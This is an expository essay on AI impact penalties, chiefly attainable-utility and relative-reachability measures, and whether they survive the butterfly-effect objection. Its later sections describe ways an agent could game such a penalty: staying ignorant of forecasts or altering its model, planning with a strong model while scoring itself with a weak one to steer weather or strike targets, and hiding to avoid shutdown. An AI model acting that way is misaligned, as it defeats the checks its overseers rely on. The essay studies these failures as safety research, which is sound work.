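# Whether attainable-utility penalties escape the butterfly-effect objection

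## The butterfly-effect objection and the penalty said to escape it

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward to discourage it from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. The usual example is a robot instructed only to cross a room, with a vase in its direct path. The instruction does not mention the vase, so a robot that simply maximises its reward takes the short path and knocks the vase over, although it could have gone around. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, used this example in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) to explain the term "side effect", which means an effect on the environment that the agent did not need to cause to achieve its objective.

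Designers could add a line about vases to the reward function, but they cannot list everything else in the room, let alone in a factory or a city, and some omissions do far more harm than others. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robotic factory assistant with a badly written reward function. If the error only sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can correct the function with little lost, but if the robot smashes expensive machinery, correcting the function won't repair it. An impact penalty would act as insurance against such irreversible mistakes. Part of its appeal, as Krakovna described it, is that "have a low impact" might be easier to capture than a full account of what people want.

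Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form. The agent maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the utility it gets from its task, R is the size of its impact and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. They also put an upper bound on u, so that the agent cannot buy an enormous impact with an enormous gain. Almost everything then depends on how one defines R. The most direct choice is a state-difference penalty, which measures how far the state of the world departs from a reference state, typically the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing. In the room with the vase this works well enough. A world with a pile of shards in it is further from the reference state than a world with a vase in it.

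### Filan's objection

In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small difference now grows into a large difference later. The butterfly effect takes its name from the idea that one wingbeat could determine whether a hurricane forms on the other side of the world a year later. This is a problem for impact penalties because AI agents act in a world that contains chaotic systems, so even their small actions could have large effects later.

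Daniel Filan, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and later the host of AXRP, put the objection as follows in April 2019. Any plan that involves running a computer to do something important releases heat, which alters the positions and momenta of air molecules and so changes the weather. Running the program also changes when people do things, perhaps because they are waiting for it to finish or because it redirects traffic through their city. They then meet different people and have different children, so the decision to run a program eventually changes who is alive.

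The later effects in this chain are harder to exclude than the early ones. A designer could leave the positions of individual molecules out of the description of the world because nobody cares about them, but any description fit for human purposes would distinguish a world containing one person from a world containing someone else instead. Filan concluded that he could not see how an impact measure would work in practice without a representation of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Getting such a representation would probably take a lot of human input, and once designers had it they might as well teach the agent human values directly and drop the impact measure. He described this as more of an impression than a belief.

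Armstrong and Levinstein had seen the same problem. They describe the "fundamental challenge" for the whole approach as the fact that everything an agent does or fails to do has a physical impact, and the rearrangement of particles compounds over time. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The consequences are large, but Armstrong and Levinstein hold that the breakfast should count as low impact because any number of trivial things could have tipped an election that close. Filan was less sure, because an agent free to influence a great many close calls could use them to steer quite a lot of the world.

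### Cooling a data centre

Filan also turned the worry into a test case called Chaotic Weather, adapted from *Low impact*, an Arbital wiki page about agents that try to avoid large side effects. An agent's job is to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or start a new ice age, which would cool the building more efficiently. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, either way of cooling eventually displaces practically every air molecule on Earth. By stipulation, both displace them by about the same amount.

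The stipulation is less artificial than it sounds. Once two possible futures of the atmosphere have diverged far enough, a given molecule's position in one is almost unrelated to its position in the other. A larger initial disturbance cannot make the positions much less related, so ordinary cooling produces the maximum distance between futures just as surely as an ice age does.

Some invented numbers show what this does to a state-difference penalty. Let the task be worth 0 if the agent does nothing, 10 if it cools the building normally and 12 if it starts an ice age. Let the penalty be 0 for doing nothing and some large number D for either of the other options. The agent then compares three totals:

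- do nothing: 0
- cool normally: 10 − μD
- start an ice age: 12 − μD

The agent does nothing if μD is greater than 12 and starts an ice age if it is less than 12. No value of μ makes normal cooling the best option, because the ice age always scores 2 higher.

So the penalty fails in one of two ways, depending on its weight. If the weight is high, the penalty rules out every action, in a data centre or anywhere else, because anything an agent does stirs the air. If the weight is low, the agent can act, but the penalty for the ice age is no larger than for ordinary cooling, so it gives no protection in the case designers most wanted it for. Arbital describes this second failure more generally: once every available action incurs the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer influences which one the agent picks. An agent that will inevitably move every molecule in the atmosphere incurs no further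 penalty for moving them where it suits its goals, even if that means deliberately causing a hurricane.

Filan raised the same point with Krakovna in 2021. He said that a butterfly that changes all of next year's weather should presumably not count as having a side effect, whereas a person who steers a hurricane into a major city should, and he asked what distinguishes the two besides people caring about one of them. Krakovna answered that a useful measure probably can't be wholly independent of human values. She did not think this was a fatal problem, because designers can build some information about human preferences into the measure, for instance by choosing which features of the world to define it over.

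In Chaotic Weather, a repair of that sort is easy to find. Average momenta over whole regions matter, not individual momenta, and an ice age shows up in the regional averages while ordinary cooling does not. But someone has to choose the averages, and many chaotic consequences, such as which children people have, do not average away.

### Measuring abilities instead of states

Alexander Turner and his co-authors measured impact differently. Their attainable-utility penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve a collection of goals, and it has no term for the distance between two states of the world. Relative reachability, a related penalty that Krakovna helped to develop, counts lost access to states. The definition of the attainable-utility penalty uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

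A Markov decision process models an agent's situation as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

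The attainable utility of a state, for a given reward function, is the expected discounted reward that an agent would collect from that state onwards if it pursued that reward function optimally. The Q-value is the same quantity with the first move fixed in advance. Q(s, a) is what the agent would collect if it took action a in state s, whether or not a was a good idea, and then pursued the reward function optimally from the next step on:

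Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the attainable utility of that state, and E is the average over possible next states. One of the available actions is the no-op, which means doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues supply the agent with its primary reward function R, which encodes the task, and also with an auxiliary set of further reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ. The agent's job is not to maximise these. It only works out how well it could do at each of them, and the penalty for an action is the total change in those prospects compared with doing nothing:

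Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The agent then maximises its primary reward with the penalty taken off:

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale is a normalising quantity, such as the sum of the auxiliary Q-values after a no-op, and λ has the same role as μ in the earlier formula. Both must be chosen more carefully in noisy environments.

The agent makes this comparison at every step, starting from its current state. Turner and colleagues call this the stepwise inaction baseline, and under it the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as for losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because of cases where an agent expects its operators to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal. If it hides, it keeps all its abilities, which is a gain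 compared with doing nothing, so a penalty that counted only losses would not penalize hiding.

The auxiliary set does not have to contain the goal that the designers should have specified. The experiments in *Conservative Agency* used randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. In another episode of AXRP (2021), Turner explained the intuition to Filan, saying that the ability to do one thing often goes with the ability to do another, and that an agent that dies can do neither. He added that he had no formal explanation for this when he wrote the paper.

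### The vase and the door

A small example shows the arithmetic. The robot is on a grid, with a vase on the square directly ahead and a door two squares beyond the vase, so the door is three moves away in a straight line. The robot can step forward and break the vase, step sideways into the next row to go around it, or do nothing. γ is 0.9, and the auxiliary set contains two reward functions. The vase goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the vase intact, and the door goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the robot at the door.

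With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The Q-value for the vase goal is therefore 10 if the robot does nothing or steps sideways, and 0 if it steps forward, because that breaks the vase and nobody can mend it.

The value the robot can attain for the door goal depends on when it can reach the door. If it steps forward now, it can arrive at the end of its third step, for a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it waits one step first, it arrives one step later, for a value of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The best route still runs straight through the vase, because the vase doesn't count toward the door goal. If the robot steps sideways, it needs four more moves and arrives at the end of the fifth step, for a value of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56.

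| Action | Q-value, vase goal | Q-value, door goal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Step forward, breaking the vase | 0 | 8.10 | 10 + 0.81 = 10.81 |
| Step sideways | 10 | 6.56 | 0 + 0.73 = 0.73 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is about fifteen times the penalty for starting to walk round it. If the scale is the sum of the no-op values, 17.29, the two penalties are roughly 0.63 and 0.04 before the robot multiplies them by λ. The sideways step has a small penalty because it takes the robot a little further from the door. This kind of penalty applies even to harmless movement, so the reward for the agent's task has to outweigh it.

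If the example also includes the weather, the robot's motor warms the air slightly whichever way the robot moves, and some weeks later storms on another continent follow different tracks. A state-difference penalty that covered the atmosphere would reach its maximum for both the forward and the sideways step, so the vase would make no noticeable difference to the total. The figures in the table do not change, because neither auxiliary reward function depends on the air, and the weather does not affect whether the vase is whole or how many moves away the door is.

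The penalty also changes the result in the data centre example if one of the auxiliary reward functions rewards growing vegetables outdoors. An ice age would wreck the agent's prospects of doing that. Ordinary cooling changes which days will be rainy but leaves the prospects of a decent crop about the same, so the agent now has a reason to prefer ordinary cooling.

The example depends on carefully chosen goals, and Filan suspected that choosing the auxiliary reward functions would amount to choosing a representation of the world again. The formula itself guarantees only that the agent incurs no penalty for chaotic divergence that leaves every auxiliary Q-value unchanged.

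## Why a different future can leave attainable utility unchanged

An action can alter the weather for the rest of time and still leave an auxiliary Q-value where it was. One possible reason is indifference, meaning that the auxiliary reward function gives no weight to anything that changed. Another is recovery: the reward function does give weight to some of the changes, but the agent can adjust its plans and do just as well as before. (Averaging over outcomes that the agent cannot predict removes some further differences, but that depends on what the agent knows.)

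### Indifference

Take the robot and the vase again, and split the state of the world into two parts. Let x stand for the robot's position and the condition of the vase, and y for the arrangement of the air. Suppose that two conditions hold:

- the auxiliary reward depends only on x
- the next x depends only on the current x and the robot's action, whatever y is

Attainable utility then depends only on x. With no steps left, the value is zero whatever the state of the air. If the value with n steps left depends only on x, then so does the value with n + 1 steps left, because the robot picks the action with the best total of immediate reward and discounted future value, and neither term depends on y. By induction, the value depends only on x for any number of steps. So even if two futures differ in the position of every air molecule, the penalty for that difference is exactly zero.

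Designers can satisfy the first condition by choosing suitable reward functions. The second depends on the world, and in a chaotic world it eventually fails because weather sometimes breaks vases. If heat from the robot's motor moves a storm from one town to another, and the storm blows in a window beside the vase, the value of the vase goal changes even though that goal contains no reward for weather.

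Discounting limits how much a change in the air can alter attainable utility. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the air cannot affect the vase or the robot during the first t steps, the attainable utilities of the two futures differ by at most γᵗ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For a storm a hundred steps away, this bound is about 0.0003 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, but about 905 out of a possible 1,000 when γ = 0.999. A distant storm can therefore matter much more to an agent that plans far ahead than to a short-sighted one, even if both have the same auxiliary set.

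Large changes can also leave attainable utility unchanged. Turner's essay *Attainable Utility Theory* (2019) proposes that people find an event impactful when it changes how well they can get what they want. Readers replied with cases in which a great deal changes but the person's prospects do not. In one, a taxi driver hears a passenger's destination, which determines where he will spend the next hour, but he has no preference among destinations. Turner answered that the driver has learned something but that his attainable utility is the same as before.

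Another reader imagined a distant planet whose inhabitants' joy and suffering cancel exactly, by the observer's own moral standards. The reader thought that vaporising the planet would still feel like a big deal, and Turner said that to him it would not. Whichever intuition is right, the formula gives Turner's result, because a reward function that values the planet at exactly zero has the same attainable utility after the planet is gone. A planet would be left out of the penalty for the same reason air molecules are, if no auxiliary goal depended on it.

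### Recovery

Many chaotic consequences, such as rain falling on different days or floods closing different roads, matter to at least one auxiliary goal. Attainable utility can stay the same despite such changes because it is defined assuming the agent follows the best policy available from each state, and that policy can differ between futures.

Suppose a robot has to cross a river to reach a door, and the route over either of two bridges takes five moves. A storm closes the north bridge in one future and the south bridge in the other. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the robot at the door, the robot can attain 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56, in both futures, because it can take whichever bridge is open. If the designers had instead measured the value of a fixed plan, such as always going north, they would have got 6.56 in one future and 0 in the other.

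The robot may also recover only part of its attainable utility. If the southern route takes seven moves instead of five, the robot attains only about 5.31 in the future where it has to go south, so it loses 1.25 because of the detour. If the storm closes both bridges, the robot loses the full 6.56, which seems right, since it can no longer get to the door.

Victoria Krakovna accepted much of this reasoning. In 2019 Turner started an online discussion titled *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, and she replied with a list of concerns, from most to least serious. The last was what she called the chaotic world, where every action, including inaction, is irreversible and each branch of the future contains different states. She concluded that an agent in such a world could probably still keep its options open.

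Her example was an auxiliary set that includes a reward function for the presence of vases. Breaking a vase makes that function harder to satisfy, even if the specific states with and without vases differ from branch to branch. The agent only needs some state with a vase to be available in its branch, not a particular one.

Krakovna agreed that chaotic effects should not be an issue, provided that designers could first find an auxiliary set not dominated by irrelevant factors, such as the positions of air molecules. Domination by irrelevant factors was at the top of her list of problems, and she thought it especially likely to arise with random goals.

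### Reachability in a world where no state recurs

Relative reachability considers the states that the agent could have reached if it had done nothing, and measures how much harder the agent's action has made each one to reach. A state n steps away has a reachability of γⁿ, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability.

The reachability of a state is the attainable utility of a goal that gives a reward of 1 for arriving at exactly that state and 0 otherwise. Relative reachability therefore works like an attainable-utility penalty that has one such goal for every state and counts only losses.

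This is a sensible way to measure lost options in a small grid. It fails badly in a chaotic world if each state is a microstate, a complete description of the world down to its smallest details. Every change matters to a goal that rewards a single microstate, since moving one molecule produces a different microstate. The agent can't recover from the change, because no other microstate is as good. Once the robot's motor has stirred the air, the robot can never reach the microstates that doing nothing would have led to. It loses all of them whether it steps around the vase or breaks it, so the penalty is the same for both.

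Turner gave two examples in the 2019 discussion to show how far the measures can come apart. In the first, a person chooses between two actions:

- rotating a huge shell of the observable universe, which nobody can ever reach, by 180 degrees
- ruining the planet, except for whatever the person needs to survive

Relative reachability gives the rotation the largest possible penalty, because every state the person can reach afterwards has the shell in the wrong position. Under attainable utility, ruining the planet is a bigger event than the rotation. Turner's explanation was that the person could never have done anything with that part of the universe.

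Something out of the agent's reach can still affect attainable utility, because a goal can reward things that the agent has no way to influence. A reward function that gave 1 per step for having a certain distant star in its original place would lose all its value when the shell turned. The example works because people do not have goals like that. A reader's comment on Turner's essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) relies on the same assumption. The reader said that moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri has a low impact, since its owner can't spend it in either place. That is true if the owner wants money for what it buys, but not if the owner is a collector who wants it to stay on the moon.

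Turner offered the second example as a physically realistic version. A person in a room can have part of a wall painted yellow, but only now, and knows no way to remove the paint soon enough for it to matter. The person can also wreck everything around them, and that option will always be available. Turner held that the paint is more serious under relative reachability, while the wreckage is more serious under attainable utility for someone with ordinary values.

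A simplified example without discounting shows how relative reachability could give this result. A person who does nothing can later reach 200 states, 100 with the surroundings intact and 100 with them wrecked, and the wall is unpainted in all of them. Painting the wall makes all 200 unreachable. Wrecking the surroundings makes only the 100 intact states unreachable, so painting the wall gets twice the penalty.

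Both examples concern a person who knows what they value, but an attainable-utility penalty has to be computed without knowing people's values. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, distinguished attainable utility as a theory of impact from the penalty as a method for building agents. In the theory, an event's impact is the change in how well someone can achieve their true goals. Since nobody can write down those goals, the penalty approximates impact using changes in how well the agent can achieve other, auxiliary goals. An example that supports the theory therefore supports the method only if changes that don't matter to people also don't affect how well the agent can achieve the auxiliary goals.

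Turner thought they often would. He described auxiliary goals that assign random weights to the pixels of the agent's camera image. If one of these goals gives a low score to yellow, the agent can look at another part of the room, so painting the wall yellow hardly changes what it can attain. This is another case of recovery. It works only if some part of the room isn't yellow, but it requires no knowledge of human values.

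### The dispute over whether the penalty is "about state"

Turner believed that these differences went deeper than the choice of formula. He complained that people kept thinking the penalty measured effects on the state of the world, and that probably only a handful had understood it. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* acknowledges that something must be physically different for an event to feel impactful, but adds that not every physical difference is enough. He compared the penalty to a calculator. The state of the solar system, which includes the calculator, determines what the display shows, but the sum is not about the solar system.

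Krakovna was unsure what it would mean for a method to be about state, and asked whether Turner meant that the agent would receive the same penalty whatever state it was in. Shah replied that the penalty certainly depends on the state. An agent that has taken over the world can achieve far more goals than before, so it incurs a large penalty. But he thought one could describe the penalty's main effects, such as discouraging an agent from acquiring resources, without mentioning particular states. He compared this to knowing whether someone has shoes on, which helps to predict whether they will leave the house but does not explain why.

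Daniel Filan wrote that if the method doesn't restrict effects on the world, "impact measure" is the wrong term for it, and he suggested "optimisation regularisation technique" instead. Turner answered that the penalty is meant to limit the agent's impact on people, where impact means how much an event matters to someone, not how much it changes the world.

Shah disagreed more directly about how new the method was. He thought the switch from states to utility functions was less fundamental than Turner did, and argued that many of the same arguments could defend a version of relative reachability that penalized gains as well as losses. After talking to Turner outside the forum, he agreed that in practice an ordinary irreversible action, such as painting a wall, would incur a much lower penalty under attainable utility than under relative reachability, because a utility function tends to depend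 on particular aspects of the state and not on all of it. But he added that relative reachability could get this benefit too if its designers described the state by a set of features.

Suppose that designers describe the robot's world by two features, the robot's square and whether the vase is whole. The description "at the door, vase whole" then fits an enormous number of microstates, and every branch of the chaotic future contains some of them. The robot can still reach a state that fits this description if it steps around the vase, but not if it breaks the vase, so relative reachability now distinguishes the two actions. Like the vase goal, it succeeds because it ignores the air. Designers can keep the air's chaos out of the penalty by leaving the air out of either the reward functions or the state description.

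One reader of Turner's essay went further and argued that a useful agent would do this unprompted. Its internal model of the world would give no weight to the air atoms it displaces, because they don't affect its goals, but would give weight to people if they are important to its plans. The reader concluded that a measure defined on the state would then work without any extra effort. This may hold for air, but it is less convincing for vases, since an agent whose task has nothing to do with vases may have no reason to include them in its model. The argument also doesn't deal with the chaotic consequences that a good model would include, such as which people are born. Those differences add nothing to the penalty only if the auxiliary goals don't depend on them or the agent can achieve those goals equally well either way.

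### A limit for actions that the agent can undo

Recovery comes with a mathematical guarantee when the agent can move back and forth between two states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved it for every reward function that depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1. If the agent can get from s to s′ in k steps with certainty, and from s′ back to s in k steps with certainty, then the two attainable utilities satisfy

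|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

If the two journeys have different lengths, k is the longer one.

The proof is short. An agent in s can always walk to s′ and then do whatever is best from there. In the worst case it earns nothing on the way, and the k steps of delay multiply the value of s′ by γᵏ. So

V(s) ≥ γᵏ · V(s′)

and therefore

V(s′) − V(s) ≤ (1 − γᵏ) · V(s′)

No attainable utility can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is the value of a reward of 1 at every step forever. Substituting this for V(s′) on the right gives the bound. Swapping s and s′ covers a difference in the other direction.

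Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 in their experiments, which makes the highest possible attainable utility 1/0.03, or about 33.3. The bound then takes these values:

| Steps needed to get back (k) | Largest possible difference | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 14% |
| 20 | 15.2 | 46% |
| 100 | 31.7 | 95% |

A version of the door goal shows that the bound cannot be tighter. The reward is 1 when the robot is at the door and 0 elsewhere. A robot at the door can stay there and collect 33.3, while one five moves away can collect 0.97⁵ × 33.3, or about 28.6. The difference is 4.7, which equals the bound for k = 5.

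The penalty compares the state one step after an action with the state one step after a no-op, so in a deterministic world the limit shrinks by a further factor of γ. For k = 5, it falls from 4.7 to about 4.6. The limit applies to each auxiliary reward function, so it also applies to their average. An agent that moves a crate and could soon move it back therefore receives only a small penalty, whatever the auxiliary goals are.

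The bound applies even to the reward function that the designers would have written if they had known how, so they get a guarantee about that function without having to specify it. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent that can always return to its initial state can therefore lose only a limited amount of value for the true goal. They also note that irreversible dynamics often make it impossible to keep the initial state reachable.

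If each state is a microstate, an agent in a chaotic world can never travel between the states being compared. The robot can step sideways and step back, but the air will not return to its earlier arrangement, and it wouldn't have stayed in that arrangement if the robot had done nothing. There is therefore no value of k to put into the formula, but that doesn't show that attainable utility has changed much. The bound applies only to states the agent can travel between, and for other states the true difference may be anything from zero to the maximum.

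Coarse-graining, which treats microstates as one state when they agree on the features being tracked, makes the bound usable again. If designers track only the robot's square and the condition of the vase, a robot that has stepped sideways is one move away from where it would otherwise have been, and no attainable utility can differ by more than 1.0 out of 33.3. A robot that has broken the vase still cannot get back to a state with an intact vase, so the vase goal can lose the full 33.3. The return does not have to be certain. If it succeeds within k steps with probability p, the same proof gives a limit of (1 − pγᵏ)/(1 − γ), so a 1% chance of failure raises the five-step limit only from 4.7 to about 5.0.

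But the coarse-grained bound covers only reward functions that give the same reward to all the microstates in a group, and it requires that the ignored details do not affect how the robot and the vase behave. These are the same two conditions that indifference requires. A reward function that gives a reward of 1 whenever a certain molecule is in the left half of the room cannot be expressed in the coarse-grained model, so the bound does not limit how much its attainable utility changes when the robot steps sideways.

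## What the agent can predict decides what it is penalised for

If a storm blows in the window beside the vase, the vase goal depends on the weather, so indifference no longer keeps the penalty at zero. The penalty may still be zero if the agent cannot tell which of its actions brings the storm. A Q-value is an average over the outcomes the agent considers possible, so two actions that lead to very different futures can have the same Q-value beforehand.

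The averaging comes from the agent's model of the world. In a deterministic world, an agent that knew the exact microstate would have only one possible next state to average over, and its Q-values would reflect every chaotic difference that mattered to a goal. No real agent knows the exact microstate, and Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of impact penalties, point out that no agent will ever have access to the true dynamics of the universe, so it must compute its impact using its own imperfect model. They think a measure should count only predictable impact.

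### A storm with a hidden cause

In a constructed example, an agent can switch on a machine or do nothing, and tomorrow will be either stormy or calm. The weather depends on the machine and on a detail of the air that the agent cannot observe. Depending on that detail, switching on the machine either causes a storm on an otherwise calm day or prevents a storm that would have come. Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to the first case.

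An auxiliary goal gives a reward of r_storm in a storm and r_calm in calm weather. Its expected reward is:

- after switching on: p · r_storm + (1 − p) · r_calm
- after doing nothing: (1 − p) · r_storm + p · r_calm

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

(2p − 1)(r_storm − r_calm)

If the goal is to dry hay, worth 10 in calm weather and 0 in a storm, the penalty (leaving out discounting) is:

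| p | Expected reward, machine on | Expected reward, doing nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The machine determines the weather in every row, and only the agent's knowledge differs. At p = 0.5, the storms the machine might cause cancel out the storms it might prevent.

They cancel because the formula averages first and then takes the difference. If designers instead worked out the difference for each arrangement of the air before averaging, they would get 10 in every row, because in each arrangement the hay dries in one future and gets soaked in the other.

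### Dependence without correlation

Park says in *Causation Beyond Manipulation* that the combination in the top row is common in chaotic systems. Philosophers have long studied the opposite case, in which two events go together although neither depends on the other. A rooster crows before sunrise, but the sun will still rise if the rooster is kept quiet. The reverse holds for a butterfly and a later tornado. A tornado at a given place and time is so unlikely that this one would very probably not have happened if the butterfly hadn't flapped its wings. Yet a tornado is about equally likely whether or not the butterfly flaps.

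These two claims are compatible because "the butterfly flaps" covers an enormous number of slightly different flaps. Even with the rest of the atmosphere fixed, a few of those flaps lead to a tornado and the others don't, with the two kinds mixed together as finely as sprinkles in a cookie. The ways of not flapping contain the same proportion of sprinkles. In the mathematics of chaos, the probability of a later event B given an earlier event A approaches the ordinary probability of B as the time between them grows:

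P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B)

Changing the flap can therefore change whether the storm happens without changing its probability. An agent that chooses between running a motor and doing nothing is also choosing between broad events, each of which could unfold in many slightly different ways, because it doesn't control exactly how the motor warms the air. If the storm is far enough off, it is equally likely under both choices, and an auxiliary goal that depends on it adds nothing to the penalty.

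Park contrasts the butterfly with a man who sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but in this case that is because no way of sneezing, or of not sneezing, could have stopped it. An attainable-utility penalty is zero for both the flap and the sneeze, even though the flap settles whether a storm happens and the sneeze has nothing to do with it. For most purposes this is what designers want. It gives the verdict Filan wanted on the butterfly without anyone having to list which storms matter.

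The analysis assumes deterministic, classical physics, and the independence is only approximate over any finite time. The independence also fails for someone who knows the exact details of the flap and the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere, because together these would raise or lower the tornado's probability. Park thinks using that knowledge would take "god-like" control and prediction.

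### Other penalties with the same protection

Attainable utility has no special claim to this mechanism. Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed describing the world by millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Their penalty is the largest gap between the probability of any combination of values if the AI is on and its probability if the AI is off:

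R = max |P(values | on) − P(values | off)|

When this is applied to the machine, with the weather as the only variable, the probability of a storm is p with the machine on and 1 − p with it off. The penalty is therefore |2p − 1|, the same factor as before, and is again zero at p = 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein count this as an advantage in a footnote. If the AI has trouble predicting a chaotic variable, the two probabilities will probably be closer together, which helps separate small inadvertent impacts from large deliberate ones.

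A penalty loses this protection if it averages distances between outcomes instead of comparing forecasts. Arbital considers defining impact as the expected distance between the outcomes of a plan and of doing nothing. If both futures start from the same arrangement of air, one is always stormy and the other always calm, so the expected distance is at its maximum however little the agent knows. Naiff and Goel suggest an expected distance as one way to formalise Armstrong and Levinstein's variables, and on this reading that small change would make the penalty vulnerable to the butterfly effect again.

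The distinction also helps with the example of a breakfast that tips an election. Armstrong and Levinstein propose to count only changes that someone could predict beforehand. Suppose two AIs serve the same breakfast and Alice wins both times. The AI that has no idea how apricots affect the vote incurs no penalty for her victory, while the one that knows apricots mean a vote for Alice is penalised for the whole election if the result affects an auxiliary goal. Filan's worry about an agent that influences many close calls applies to the second AI.

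### Better forecasts, larger penalties

As the agent's forecasts improve, p moves away from 0.5 and the penalty for the machine rises from 0 towards 10. An agent could therefore pass every test with a crude model of the weather and then, after an upgrade, refuse to do ordinary work. Naiff and Goel discuss this as a general problem with impact measures. Designers do not want an agent's judgement of what is low impact to diverge from people's as the agent learns more, and Naiff and Goel found little work on how to prevent this.

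Arbital describes a more abrupt version, in which an agent models only a few causal links during training and later realises that everything it does influences everything else, so all its actions suddenly incur the maximum penalty. Averaging makes this less likely. An agent with p = 0.5 already knows that the machine determines the weather, and its penalty rises only when it learns the direction of that influence.

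There may be a limit to how much the agent can learn to predict. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, and gives about ten days as the limit for weather. Park notes that the full equations of fluid motion may impose a finite prediction horizon however precise the initial data are. On that view, even a superhuman forecaster's penalty would leave out next year's storms, but a good forecaster would still have to count next week's storms in the penalty for every harmless action.

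Arbital has a different objection to counting only foreseeable impacts, that doing so seems to confuse the map with the territory. But an attainable-utility penalty still penalises releasing poison into the environment when the agent doesn't know who will be hurt, at least in a simple case. Suppose the poison will ruin one of 1,000 towns, and the auxiliary set contains one goal for each town, worth 1 if the town stays healthy. If the agent knows which town will suffer, one Q-value falls by 1. If it doesn't know, 1,000 Q-values fall by 0.001 each, and the sum is still 1. Not knowing the victim doesn't reduce the penalty, because the poison harms someone in every case and the changes all have the same sign. In the storm example, the changes cancel because they have opposite signs.

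A more serious difficulty is that the agent can reduce its penalty by knowing less. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent whose impact depends on its own model has an incentive to change the model so that it "believes" its impact is low. In a milder version, the agent only avoids information, without tampering with its model. Suppose the task is worth 3, the agent can complete it only by switching on the machine, and a reliable forecast is available. If the agent reads the forecast, p becomes 0 or 1, the penalty is 10 either way, and the task is no longer worth doing. If it leaves the forecast unread, the penalty is 0 and it gains 3.

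### Storms made to order

To use the weather deliberately, an agent would have to find the small disturbance that leads to the outcome it wants. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, did this in a computer model. They started from the atmosphere of 22 September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was moving north over the Atlantic. The model, NeuralGCM, combines physical equations with a component learned from data, and it lets researchers calculate how each change in the initial conditions would alter the forecast. In 1,000 rounds of adjustment, they searched for small changes to those conditions that would, two days later, put a very deep storm near the part of the American mid-Atlantic coast where Hurricane Sandy came ashore in 2012. The search also penalised large changes.

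Lower central pressure means a more intense storm. Without the changes, the model put a storm of 976 hectopascals near Nova Scotia, but with them the storm turned sharply west and deepened to 919, well below Sandy's 940. Hakim and Agrawal then ran 1,000 forecasts with random temperature changes of comparable average size, and none came close to the position or intensity of the optimised storm. The same search on four other hurricanes lowered their final pressures from 984–989 hectopascals to 922–936.

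The forecast distinguishes an aimed disturbance from an accidental one, even when both are initially the same size, because the aimed disturbance makes one particular storm likely. An impact penalty based on an auxiliary goal that depends on the coast would therefore be large for the aimed disturbance, as long as the agent computed the penalty with the model it had used for aiming.

Hakim and Agrawal searched with a grid too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. They don't know how much that affects the result, although versions of the model with finer grids gave storms only slightly weaker, at 927 and 929 hectopascals. They also can't say how probable such a storm is. Most of the effect came from changes to the wider atmosphere, especially a trough in the jet stream, rather than to the hurricane itself. No cooling plant could rearrange a trough directly, so the study shows that a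 suitable disturbance exists in the model but leaves open whether an agent could produce one.

### Deliberately weak models

In the discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna ranked butterfly effects as her second most serious concern. She wrote that people get around them by holding each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict, but she worried that an agent built on the same principle might have an incentive to cause butterfly effects on purpose. The easiest solution she could see was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which she said had "obvious usefulness costs". For example, an agent that can't forecast storms can't route ships around them.

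Restricting only the model that computes the penalty, while letting the agent plan with its best one, avoids this drawback but makes Krakovna's worry worse. Suppose that, in the machine example, a storm would help with the agent's task. The planning model gives p = 1, so the agent can predict that switching on the machine will bring the storm. The penalty model gives p = 0.5, so the penalty is zero. The agent can then change the world in any way without a penalty, as long as it works through effects that the weaker model can't predict. For instance, it could destroy a chosen target with lightning, a possibility that Arbital raises.

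### Chaotic Hurricanes

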